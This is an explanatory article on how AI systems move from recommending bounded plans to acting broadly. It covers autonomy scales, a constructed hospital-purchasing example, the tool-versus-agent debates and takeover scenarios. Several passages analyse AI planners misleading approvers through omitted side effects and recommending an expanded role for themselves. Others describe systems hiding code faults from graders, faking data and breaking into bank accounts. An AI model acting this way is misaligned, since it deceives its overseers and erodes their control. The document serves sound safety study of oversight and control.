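# From limited plan recommendations to broad action: intermediate stages in AI development

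## What limits a recommended plan, and how each limit can loosen

Some AI systems recommend a plan and leave the decision to a person, as when a navigation app proposes a route or a chatbot drafts a work schedule. Others take actions themselves, such as sending messages, running commands on a computer or buying goods, and may work for hours or days towards a goal that someone set at the start. Many arrangements lie between these two, and a single system can pass through several of them as its owners add permissions, lengthen its tasks or stop reading its proposals closely. Writers on AI safety and regulation are interested in this shift because a person's judgement is the main safeguard at the beginning and may count for very little by the end.

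A *plan recommendation* is a course of action that an AI system proposes to a person, the *approver*, who accepts, changes or rejects it. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, which are software functions that let it do things like edit a file or place an order.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "agent". They report that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that places one order on command might count as an agent because it uses a tool, yet not meet Anthropic's definition. This confusion hinders users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because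 they did not know how far it would go.

Two things describe a system better than its label does: how broad its plans are, and who checks them and carries them out. A *bounded plan* is limited in goal, duration, resources, domain and side effects, so that a reviewer can say in advance what it may affect. *Latitude* is how much a system may do before a person must decide something, whereas capability is what the system is able to do. People grant latitude by issuing permissions and budgets, or by ceasing to check. People in the field have long disputed whether an AI that only recommends plans is safer, and much of the dispute depends on whether a writer has in mind the breadth of the plan or who checks it and carries it out.

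### The limits one by one

Five limits determine how broad a plan can be. The first is the *goal*, which is narrow when it specifies a finished result, such as a list of items that are running low. It loosens when the system is given a condition to maintain, such as "no shortages". That work has no last step, and the system chooses how to do it.

The *horizon* is how far into the future a plan, or the goal it serves, reaches. A one-week plan may serve a three-year goal, and an approver who reads only the plan will miss this. As the horizon lengthens, evidence of whether the plan was good arrives later, perhaps after the approver has had to decide on the next one.

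*Resources* include money, computing time, staff hours and passwords. A fixed sum for one task is a tight limit, a budget that the system may divide among tasks is looser, and permission to obtain more resources is looser still. The *domain* is the set of accounts, files, departments and subjects that the plan may involve. Technical work that looks routine, such as connecting one more database, can loosen this limit.

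*Side effects* are changes that a plan causes outside its goal. To limit them, someone has to list what the plan must not change, which requires imagining the damage beforehand. This limit can also loosen if the list stays the same while the plan grows to affect things that aren't on it.

The remaining three limits concern control. *Review* is tight when the approver has enough time and information to assess the plan and the authority to refuse it. It loosens when the approver checks only a sample, or checks only after the plan has been carried out. Review can also fail when the procedure is followed, through *nominal approval*, which is approval given without an assessment that could have led to refusal. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it, or to overlook what the machine omits even when evidence of it is available.

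*Execution* concerns who does the work. Under the tightest limit, a person does it. Under a looser one, the agent does it after a *permission prompt*, a request for consent to one action, such as running a command. Under the loosest, the agent acts without a prompt. The last limit is *who starts the task*. A person may ask for each piece of work, a calendar may trigger it every Monday, or the system may begin whenever its own monitoring gives it a reason.

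### Two scales of control

Engineers were grading ways to divide work between people and computers decades before today's AI agents appeared. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots for this work were not yet feasible, so the two engineers looked for ways to give computers part of the job and set out the options as ten levels.

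In the condensed form that later authors usually copy, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it executes its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Plan recommendations occupy levels 2 to 4. The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the human's silence starts to count as consent at level 6.

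Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that the original table's title confined the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", though later researchers applied them to whole jobs. A level therefore doesn't show how wide a task is, since a computer can be at level 10 whether it opens one valve or runs a port. Johnson and colleagues point out that virtually any machine is "fully autonomous" if its task is defined narrowly enough. The robot cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a driving contest, could navigate a set course alone but could not have managed a trip to buy groceries.

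They also doubt that the lower levels always give the computer less power. A plan recommendation offers the human a choice among options the computer has filtered. If the human has no other way of learning what the options are, this offer may give the computer more influence than a higher level would.

A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names its five levels after the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, which is close to latitude. It illustrates every level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same.

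- As an *operator*, the user plans the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page or completes a line of code when the user wants it.
- As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's draft plan directly, takes some of the tasks and can take over any of the others at any point.
- As a *consultant*, the user comments on the plan and on the findings. The agent does the revising, and the user may have no means of taking control of the work.
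- As an *approver*, the user sees the plan only for information. The agent makes contact when it is stuck, when it needs a password, or before an action that requires a sign-off.
- As an *observer*, the user can read an activity log and press an emergency off switch.

"Approver" is narrower here than in the general sense, which would also cover a consultant who sends a plan back. In the example, an agent at the approver level settles much by itself. It picks the datasets, skips articles it cannot open, and asks the user for little more than an access key and the format of the report. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, has since adopted the five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

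Both scales measure control over execution, and neither measures how broad the plan is. Feng and colleagues mention long time horizons at the consultant and observer levels, but they hold the request fixed throughout, so a broad goal and a narrow one can receive the same grade. Both scales also assume a request, so neither has a separate level for a system that begins work unasked. Johnson and colleagues note that in the 1978 scheme only the human can request options, and Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI system.

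Some scales for grading AI systems include how broadly a system can act, but they combine this with how much control people have over it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several scales. In one, people determine the available actions at level 4, while level 5 has "unbounded actions". In another, moving from level 4 to level 5 means going from day-long tasks to tasks that take a week or a month. A system that moves up one level on a combined scale may have gained a larger domain, a longer time horizon or less supervision, and you can't tell which from the level alone.

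### Limits on the system itself

The limits so far apply to a plan or to how it is handled. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, places limits on the AI system and its effects. A *Bounded AI* can have large effects, but they stay within a chosen domain of application and obey constraints that prevent large damage there. Its opposite, an Unbounded AI, is a system for which nobody can justify an upper limit on capabilities low enough to rule out catastrophe.

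Applying the definition requires asking what bounds the system's effects inside the domain, what bounds them outside it, and how readily people can interrupt the effects in each case. A system is a Bounded AI if the answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. When the possible effects are larger or less certain, there must be stronger assurance that people can interrupt them.

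One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids (small lab-grown models of organs). A trustworthy outside party assesses every experiment before the assistant runs it. The assistant must also lack certain abilities, including persuasion and the computer engineering skills needed to copy itself elsewhere.

A bounded plan differs from Bounded AI because its bounds apply to a single proposal, and a very capable system can produce both bounded and sweeping plans. Eric Drexler's idea of an AI service, which Mateusz lists as a relative of Bounded AI, is closer to a bounded plan. Such a service delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

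Mateusz leaves open whether systems that are both useful enough and limited enough exist, and how long such a system would stay within its limits. It could exceed them by learning, or because people modified it or its environment changed. Part of the case for optimism is that models in early 2025 could excel at one task and fail at an easier one, but Mateusz does not claim to know how long that unevenness would last.

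### A constructed example: the hospital storeroom

In this invented example, a hospital gives its purchasing officer an AI stock assistant for a storeroom of gloves, syringes and many other supplies. Over two years, the hospital extends the assistant's duties five times.

| Stage | What changed | Which limit moved | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant lists this week's reorders | The officer reads a list instead of counting shelves; she still decides and orders | None; this is a plan recommendation with a bounded plan | The officer |
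| 2. It ranks suppliers | It now weighs price against reliability | Goal and domain | The officer; low-ranked suppliers see only that sales fall |
| 3. It drafts the orders | The officer corrects a finished form that she used to write herself | Review | The officer |
| 4. It places orders after a click | It has a login to the ordering system | Execution | The IT department, which issues the login |
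| 5. It places orders below €500 unprompted | Small orders need no click, and the officer gets a weekly summary | Review, resources and who starts the task | The finance department, which sets the limit; the officer, who sees fewer permission prompts |
| 6. It holds a standing goal of preventing shortages, with a budget and power to negotiate | It chooses when to buy, from whom and on what terms | Goal, horizon, resources, domain and side effects | Managers, who sign off the budget; suppliers; later, perhaps, other hospitals |

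Stages 4, 5 and 6 each leave a record because somebody outside the storeroom has to agree to something, whereas stages 2 and 3 could arrive in a software update. Yet the assistant first makes a value judgement at stage 2, when it produces a ranking. The doubt that Johnson and colleagues raise about filtered options applies directly to that ranking, because an officer who looks only at the top three suppliers never considers the fourth.

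At Stage 4, a person is still in charge of every order, at least formally. If sixty orders wait each Monday and the officer clears them in ten minutes, she spends an average of ten seconds on each. That may be plenty for gloves from the usual supplier but far too little for a drug with a new dosage. The permission prompts and the log look the same whether or not she had enough time.

The €500 limit at stage 5 applies to each order but doesn't cap the number of orders. Twelve orders of €450 in a week would total €5,400 without anyone having to approve them. Finance could prevent this by setting a weekly ceiling.

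At stage 6 the assistant can meet its goal in ways that no one at the hospital has anticipated. It might buy up masks before the influenza season and leave the hospital across town without any, or sign a three-year contract to secure a supply of syringes. Either action could be sensible, but it would commit the hospital well beyond this week's reorders.

The ten-level scale shows very little of this last change, even though all five limits on the width of the plan have moved. At stage 5 the assistant acts and then informs the officer, which is level 7. If it still reports every purchase at stage 6, it stays at level 7. The user's role can also stay the same, because approver, one of the five user roles, fits both stages if the assistant asks before it exceeds its limit or its budget.

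### Two routes

The storeroom reached stage 6 through two kinds of change, which can also occur separately. In one, the plan widens while people still execute it. Without ever giving the assistant a login, the hospital might ask it for a year's purchasing strategy, then a redesign of the storeroom, then a scheme to share stock across the region, while staff sign every contract themselves. The assistant is still at level 4 on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, since it only makes suggestions. But each signature now covers one part of a plan that perhaps nobody in the building could have drawn up, and staff can refuse one part more easily than they can judge the whole. If the plan widens far enough, the result is a *decision handoff*, in which AI systems in practice settle the decisions, even if people keep the formal right to refuse.

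On the other route, the system carries out the plan itself, but the plan stays narrow. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that navigates and manages inventory by itself inside a fenced facility, where supervisors can override or redirect it. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs constantly in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums unsupervised. Nobody checks the individual actions in these cases, but a reviewer can still say in advance what the system may act on. Mateusz's Bounded AI is in effect a proposal to stop on this route, since it would allow a system to act, but only within a narrow domain.

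Researchers who build tests have found a similar separation useful. *OS-MAP* (2025), a collection of 416 computer tasks across 15 applications, sorts the tasks by how much the agent does alone and, independently, by how broad a range of demands it must be able to handle. The second measure concerns transferable skill, so it only partly matches the width of a plan. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) offers a closer match. It compares the degree of autonomy with a scale of how far a technology changes the task itself, and finds that a tool at any level of autonomy can fall anywhere on that scale.

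Each kind of change makes the other easier. A hospital that already follows the assistant's yearly strategy only has to give the assistant a login, and one whose assistant already reorders gloves on its own only has to add more goods to the list. The last step is small compared with its effects, and the department that takes it may not know about the earlier ones.

### Why capability and latitude need separate measurements

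In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) place agents on a sliding scale on which people give up more control as the system becomes more autonomous. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, though capability influences it. An agent that does very well on tests has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

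However, weak agents are not always given simple tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on agents that could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. The study places them at level 2 of Mirsky's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, because level 3 requires an agent to notice its own limits and hand control back. A low level on this scale therefore does not mean that an agent has narrow permissions.

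An assistant's permissions and abilities can also change at different times, and different people control them. A hospital can double its assistant's spending limit in an afternoon without changing the software. A supplier can replace the underlying model with a more capable one overnight, allowing the assistant to do more under the same permissions than it could when they were approved. Testing the model alone may not reveal this change because, as Mateusz observes, surrounding software can expand a model's abilities and monitoring can reduce them.

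Benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that yield a success rate, are an established measure of capability, but latitude has no equivalent yet. Cihon and colleagues score autonomy by inspecting the code that runs an agent, which requires few resources and avoids the risk of a live trial. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the agent and user interact. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which an agent first attempts a task alone. If it falls short of a set success rate, a standby user gives a little more help in each round, starting with approvals, then advice, then shared work, until the agent succeeds. The least help the agent needs to succeed determines its level of autonomy.

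That procedure measures how much involvement an agent needs. A hospital also has to know how much involvement it has actually given up, which it would check by looking at logins, spending limits and the record of refusals. Feng and colleagues give a reason to check the refusals. They compare an agent that earns money entirely by itself with one that fails to do so only because it lacks an approval. A safety test would rate the second as less dangerous, but if a user can give the approval with one click, the risks are similar.

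## Arguments over whether an AI that only recommends plans is safer

An AI system that only recommends plans leaves the decision to act to a person, who may need just one click to approve. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2012 about whether this makes the system safer. That year, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He complained that the group had neglected the difference between an AI that works as a *tool* and one that works as an *agent*.

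Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program isn't designed to get drivers to follow its route, so it has no incentive to deceive them. Karnofsky thought that even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual work people do, could operate this way, and that it would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

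Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given their data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely results and the alternatives that scored well, whereas an agent executes the action. Anyone who can separate the calculation from the execution can therefore have a tool, and Karnofsky believed that programmers could do this with most or all modern software.

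Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), two of his points were that a tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously the way AGI should or will be developed. Later writers worked out both points in more detail.

### What the approver learns from a summary

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong accepted Karnofsky's two steps and looked closely at the summary. Suppose someone asks a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The most efficient plan is to kill all humans, which anyone would reject if it were stated outright. But the plan will be a set of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, run a certain algorithm and email a certain politician, and the approver will depend on the summary to learn what they would cause.

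Somebody must therefore define a good summary. If the definition is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, a plan could satisfy it by altering people's minds until they agree. The people approving plans can't solve this by picking the best of several summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Armstrong thought spot checks would help, though not enough to rely on.

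He also considered plans that people carry out step by step. People can stop when a step looks bad, so a plan whose harm shows early will fail and score poorly. High-scoring plans will be ones that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late.

Readers objected that Armstrong had assumed a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. One suggested that simpler AIs could monitor more complex ones. Another pointed to spam filters, which sort email faster than any person by a method engineers understand. A third answered that almost everything else in machine learning was harder to inspect than a spam filter, which is still true of today's large language models.

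The discussion also exposed an ambiguity in the phrase "best plan". A program can score a plan by what would happen if people carried it out, or by what will happen if the program displays it. When it scores by display, the approver's reaction becomes part of the score:

*value of displaying a plan = (chance of acceptance × value if accepted) + (chance of refusal × value if refused)*

Suppose a program can recommend either of two plans, and a refused plan is worth nothing. Plan X is worth 10, and the approver accepts it 90% of the time. Plan Y is worth 14 but has an ugly side effect that the score ignores. The approver accepts Y 50% of the time if the description is honest and 95% of the time if it omits the side effect. If plans are scored by the expected result of showing them to the approver, X earns 9, the honest version of Y earns 7 and the misleading version earns 13.3. If they are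 scored by the result of carrying them out, Y earns 14 regardless of its description.

Scoring by execution thus gives no reward for misleading the approver, although it still ranks Y first. Eric Drexler recommended this scoring in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that a program can optimise advice for the results it would have if accepted, without optimising it to be accepted. But developers may not get the rule they intend. If they train a system on approvers' ratings, they reward acceptance, and Karnofsky's reason for trusting the tool no longer holds.

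### When the best plan is to use the planner more

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong gave a reason why an AI that only recommends plans might recommend turning itself into an agent. A good plan makes the best use of the resources its owner controls, such as money, energy and influence, and the AI is one of those resources. If it is the most effective of them, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this openly, or it might merely lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

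The argument needs four premises: the planner includes itself among the available resources, it is better at the work than the alternatives, more of that work would further the goal, and plans are not scored lower for widening the planner's role. Google Maps does not meet the first premise, because its map of the roads does not include Google Maps. A language model can meet it easily, since it can describe what AI agents do and suggest using one. The second premise becomes true of more tasks as systems improve.

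The argument doesn't require the AI to desire power, despite the word "want" in the title. Suppose the hospital's purchasing officer asks her stock assistant how to prevent syringe shortages, and it recommends that she let it place the orders because she is away on Fridays. That advice may be honest and correct. One of Armstrong's readers worried about this kind of case and asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

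Another reader objected that a person can tell a tool to do a finite task and stop. Someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get a route to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the tool's activity but doesn't restrict what the plan contains. The objection holds for narrow requests, but Armstrong is right about broad ones. To block a promotion, someone has to list it among the forbidden side effects and then check for it. That is easy when the plan requires a login, but much harder when the plan works best if staff come back to the assistant every week.

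### Why users might replace an adviser with an agent

Even if advisers are safer, people may not keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent. Gwern's first argument is about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

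People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where teams of humans and computers compete, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

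The economic argument depends on the human step being a bottleneck and on mistakes being minor enough to risk removing it. Both conditions hold in chess, but less well in the storeroom, where the officer's ten minutes add little to a delivery that takes days and a wrong order might harm a patient. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

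On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to look at, which examples to study and which experiments to run. For instance, a clinical trial that adapts to its early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. He also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose only to communicate, and that it does better wherever other actions help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring.

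"Action" has a very broad meaning in the proof. Much of Gwern's evidence concerns choices inside a computation, such as attention, which lets a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input. A system can make such choices constantly and still only recommend plans. The argument supports giving a system more latitude only where the missing information must come from acting in the world, as when a chemist must run a reaction or a hospital must try a new supplier.

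Gwern also uses Karnofsky's example of a navigation app against him. When many drivers follow the same app, their choices change the traffic. Each driver may take the fastest route available, yet all of them may arrive later. This effect is related to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down. A system that only recommends plans can therefore have large side effects even when people carry out every plan.

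By 2023, events had partly supported both Karnofsky and Gwern. One reader of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing generative AI, which responds when people prompt it, but thought Gwern was ultimately proving right because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. This is evidence about what kinds of AI people will build, but it doesn't settle how dangerous those systems will be.

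### Plans for situations that do not exist

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the danger of AI that only recommends plans, in an online discussion hosted by MIRI. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what would make such a system safe. If a superintelligence designs a microscopic machine, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

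Ngo then considered a narrower case, in which someone gives the planner a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and it returns a plan that would work there. The plan aims at an outcome, but the planner is not trying to achieve anything in the world where it runs, so it need not care what happens in that world.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He gave several reasons to doubt that the gain was large. Training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as natural selection did not produce animals that explicitly aim to spread their genes. A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in an imagined situation might do the same to its actual readers. Someone could also enter a description of the real world as the "hypothetical", and the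 planner would then work on real problems with no change to its internals.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, noted that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but thought it small, because the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being an agent. He meant that a short instruction could pass the planner's output straight to a machine.

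Ngo next asked whether training could lead a planner to spend, for example, 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, particularly if it can output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of microscopic machines that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He added that he could write a perfectly safe short plan himself, one that told Ngo to go and save the world. In his view, the danger depends on how hard a system must work to find a plan. He argued that finding a plan that can succeed at something very difficult requires a search that takes in many complicated facts about the world, and that such a search is dangerous if it is aimed even slightly wrong.

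Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being able to even try to take over the world. He also thought it plausible that a system could prove theorems at a superhuman level without being an agent. When Ngo wrote up his own case later that month, Yudkowsky partly agreed with a passage about training methods, but he attributed the benefit to the tasks being bounded and little or none of it to human feedback.

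Ngo also imagined an AI scientist that trains on experiments lasting hours or days and loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky considered a deliberately short attention span a sensible precaution. But he said, from memory, that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. If that is typical, developers can't assume that a system trained on short tasks will fail at longer ones.

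### Curing cancer and winning at chess

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon's partly fictionalised dialogue with John Wentworth, raises a similar worry without assuming an agent. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Human values are complicated, so most ways of acquiring resources will violate some of them. An *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, has to take its plan from this list.

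Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could inspect each plan and reject the harmful ones. But the researcher may not recognise a harmful plan, and may have to read a huge number of plans before reaching a good one.

Ngo responded by replacing "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument is plainly wrong about chess, and he was willing to grant it for the galaxy, so its form alone cannot show whether it is right about cancer. Humans need a good deal of agency to cure cancer, but they are also poorly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why simple programs beat them at chess. Perhaps a system with less agency than a person could beat humans at medical research too.

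One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argued that a task's danger depends on its difficulty and its isolation from the real world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, and starting a billion-dollar company are both difficult, but only the first is isolated, because starting a company involves a great many people. Another commenter asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

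Someone else argued that even an oracle that only gives chess advice could be unsafe. If it searched for the plan most likely to win, it might advise the player to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, as a veiled threat to reveal an affair. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would complete such tasks better, but saw no reason to think that playing chess very well required such a system.

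The Madrid example works only if the oracle keeps looking for a plan that is more certain to win after it has found a good one. A person can instead ask for a plan that is good enough. Wentworth's argument also depends on how the system searches. It is about all possible plans, whereas a language model learns from human writing and tends to suggest the kinds of plans that humans make.

In a story Soares told in 2017, a machine instructed to fill a cauldron might flood the room to maximise the chance that the cauldron is full. Readers of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* observed that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense. This is evidence against the fear that AI systems will take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how they would approach curing cancer, because nobody has written down a plan that works, and human examples give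 the least guidance there.

### The case for bounded and short-term systems

Several researchers argue that people can get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building the kind of planner that Yudkowsky fears. Drexler describes AI development as a growing collection of bounded services. Research consists of many bounded tasks, so people could automate it, including AI research, without creating a single agent with a long-term goal. For planning, some systems would propose options, others would criticise them, and people would choose. He argues that developers can make collusion between the systems difficult by giving them different knowledge and roles and not letting them remember earlier exchanges.

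This answers Armstrong's worry about summaries better than Karnofsky did, because the approver no longer depends on one source. It does less to address the breadth of the combined plan, since a hospital that buys through several narrow services may still never review its purchasing strategy as a whole.

In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman divide work by whether people can judge it when it is finished. People can judge a piece of software or a bridge design on its merits, but they can't assess a company's long-term strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at the checkable work, which also suits current training methods because it is easy to grade. They therefore compare a long-term AI with humans who have short-term AI systems to help them, rather than with unaided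 humans.

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways to run a company. In one, an AI adviser suggests a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. In the other, an AI chief executive pursues a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company keeps following it. They compare this strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which is justified by an enormous tree of moves and replies. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in business. The real world is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow, and beyond some horizon even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule.

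Barak and Edelman also cite data from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above and earned a third as much. They take this as a hint that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with long horizons. This is weak evidence, because executives also need experience and other skills that the test didn't measure, and because we can infer little about systems far outside the human range from how test scores relate to careers among humans.

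The argument from chaos is stronger, but it applies to some long-term plans more than others. Nobody can forecast next year's weather in detail, yet a company that steadily accumulates money and technology can be fairly confident of having more options next year, whatever happens. A planner could benefit from a long horizon in the same way, without predicting much.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing goals from the system altogether. One part of their "Scientist AI" forms theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both report how uncertain their results are. The system is designed to understand the world rather than to imitate or please people. It could speed up research, and it could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action will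 cause harm, so that software can block the action if that probability is too high.

The proposal answers one of Gwern's objections. He noticed that GPT-3, an early large language model, had learned to imitate an agent just by predicting text, and a system that explains human behaviour without copying it might avoid this. Yudkowsky's objection about routing is harder to answer. A user could ask Scientist AI which action would most probably achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and repeat. The system would still have no goal, but the user and the system together would form an agent. The proposal therefore protects much better against goals that arise by accident in training than against people who want an agent.

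### How "short-term" can lengthen

According to one reply to Barak and Edelman, short-term systems are safer, but a policy of building them may change little. At any given time, AI systems can work usefully and, as far as anyone can tell, safely only up to some time horizon. A cautious company would build systems only up to that horizon. A company interested only in profit would do much the same, because systems with longer horizons don't yet work well enough to sell. As the workable horizon grows, both companies would build longer-horizon systems.

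Suppose a developer starts with tasks that take a week and doubles the length whenever the last extension has gone well. After seven doublings, the tasks take 128 weeks, almost two and a half years. At every point, the developer could truthfully have called its product short-term, since each version reached only a little further than one people already trusted. Longer tasks also take longer to show their results, so the developer must either wait for them or extend the length again before knowing whether the last extension was safe.

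Barak answered that economics might halt the process, because training over longer horizons gives a weaker learning signal and has much less data to draw on. If costs rise steeply and returns diminish, the most profitable horizon could long remain far too short for planning a takeover. The critics proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on these economics. Researchers would choose a task with a long horizon and try to solve it using only systems trained over a shorter one, for example by dividing a year-long project into pieces that people can check separately.

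An AI's planning horizon may also lengthen without anyone choosing a longer task. A company might grade an AI programmer by what users report in the first hour after its code goes live, so code whose faults stay hidden for an hour earns a good grade. If the company finds the problem a month later and trains the system not to repeat it, the system may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them for more than a month. In the second case, the company has trained the system toward a longer-term goal while trying to fix its behavior on a short-term task. This is less likely when the faults harm the company than when they harm others, because a company that suffers from them has good reason to look for this behavior.

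### Which claims depend on real systems

Some of these points don't depend on what future systems are like. A planner can recommend a larger role for itself without any motive to gain one, and both sides accept that a machine can be very strong at an isolated, bounded task and remain safe. They disagree about the intermediate stages, where tasks involve people and markets and a person still approves the result. Each side's position on those stages relies on claims that only observation can test.

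| Claim | Who relies on it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| An approver can spot a harmful plan from its summary | Karnofsky; Armstrong doubts it | How often approvers refuse bad plans that testers have planted |
| Removing the approver brings large gains | Gwern | The same work with and without an approval step, counting the cost of errors |
| Systems trained on bounded tasks stay within them | Ngo, in part; Yudkowsky doubts it | Tests in which going beyond the task would help and the system is able to do so |
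| Long-range planning gives AI little advantage | Barak and Edelman | AI strategies against simple rules in ventures that last for years |
| Long horizons remain expensive to train | Barak; his critics doubt it | The length of the tasks that developers train for and sell |

Yudkowsky's claim about searches for very powerful plans is the hardest to test because it concerns systems that could design things no human team could. He says weaker systems can do a great deal safely, so good behaviour from a system that orders syringes would fit his view and Ngo's equally well.

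## Scenarios of the passage from advice to broad action

A scenario describes a possible future step by step. The writer of a scenario about AI has to say who gives a system more latitude, what they hope to gain and why nobody takes it back, so readers can check whether each step makes sense. A scenario that passes this check is coherent but may still be very unlikely. If it has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 26%, and every detail that makes it easier to picture lowers that figure. Several scenarios can lead to the same outcome, though, so the outcome may be more likely than any one of them.

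Four accounts published between 2021 and 2025 begin with AI systems whose work people can judge and go on to a time when human judgement no longer affects the result. They differ on when and why this happens.

### A falling number of incidents

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2012 critique began the dispute over tools and agents, published one of these scenarios in 2023. He assumed that people would do little to prepare, and he thought its details were very unlikely to match what would happen.

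In Karnofsky's story, companies first use AI for narrow jobs such as customer service. The systems sometimes give false or offensive answers, so the companies penalise those answers in training, and they become rarer. Later, AI systems contribute about as much to some research teams as a top human scientist would, and companies start to give them open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells the existing ones. More serious incidents follow, in which systems meant to make money break into bank accounts and systems meant to improve algorithms fake the data. The companies again penalise what they catch, and the number of known incidents falls.

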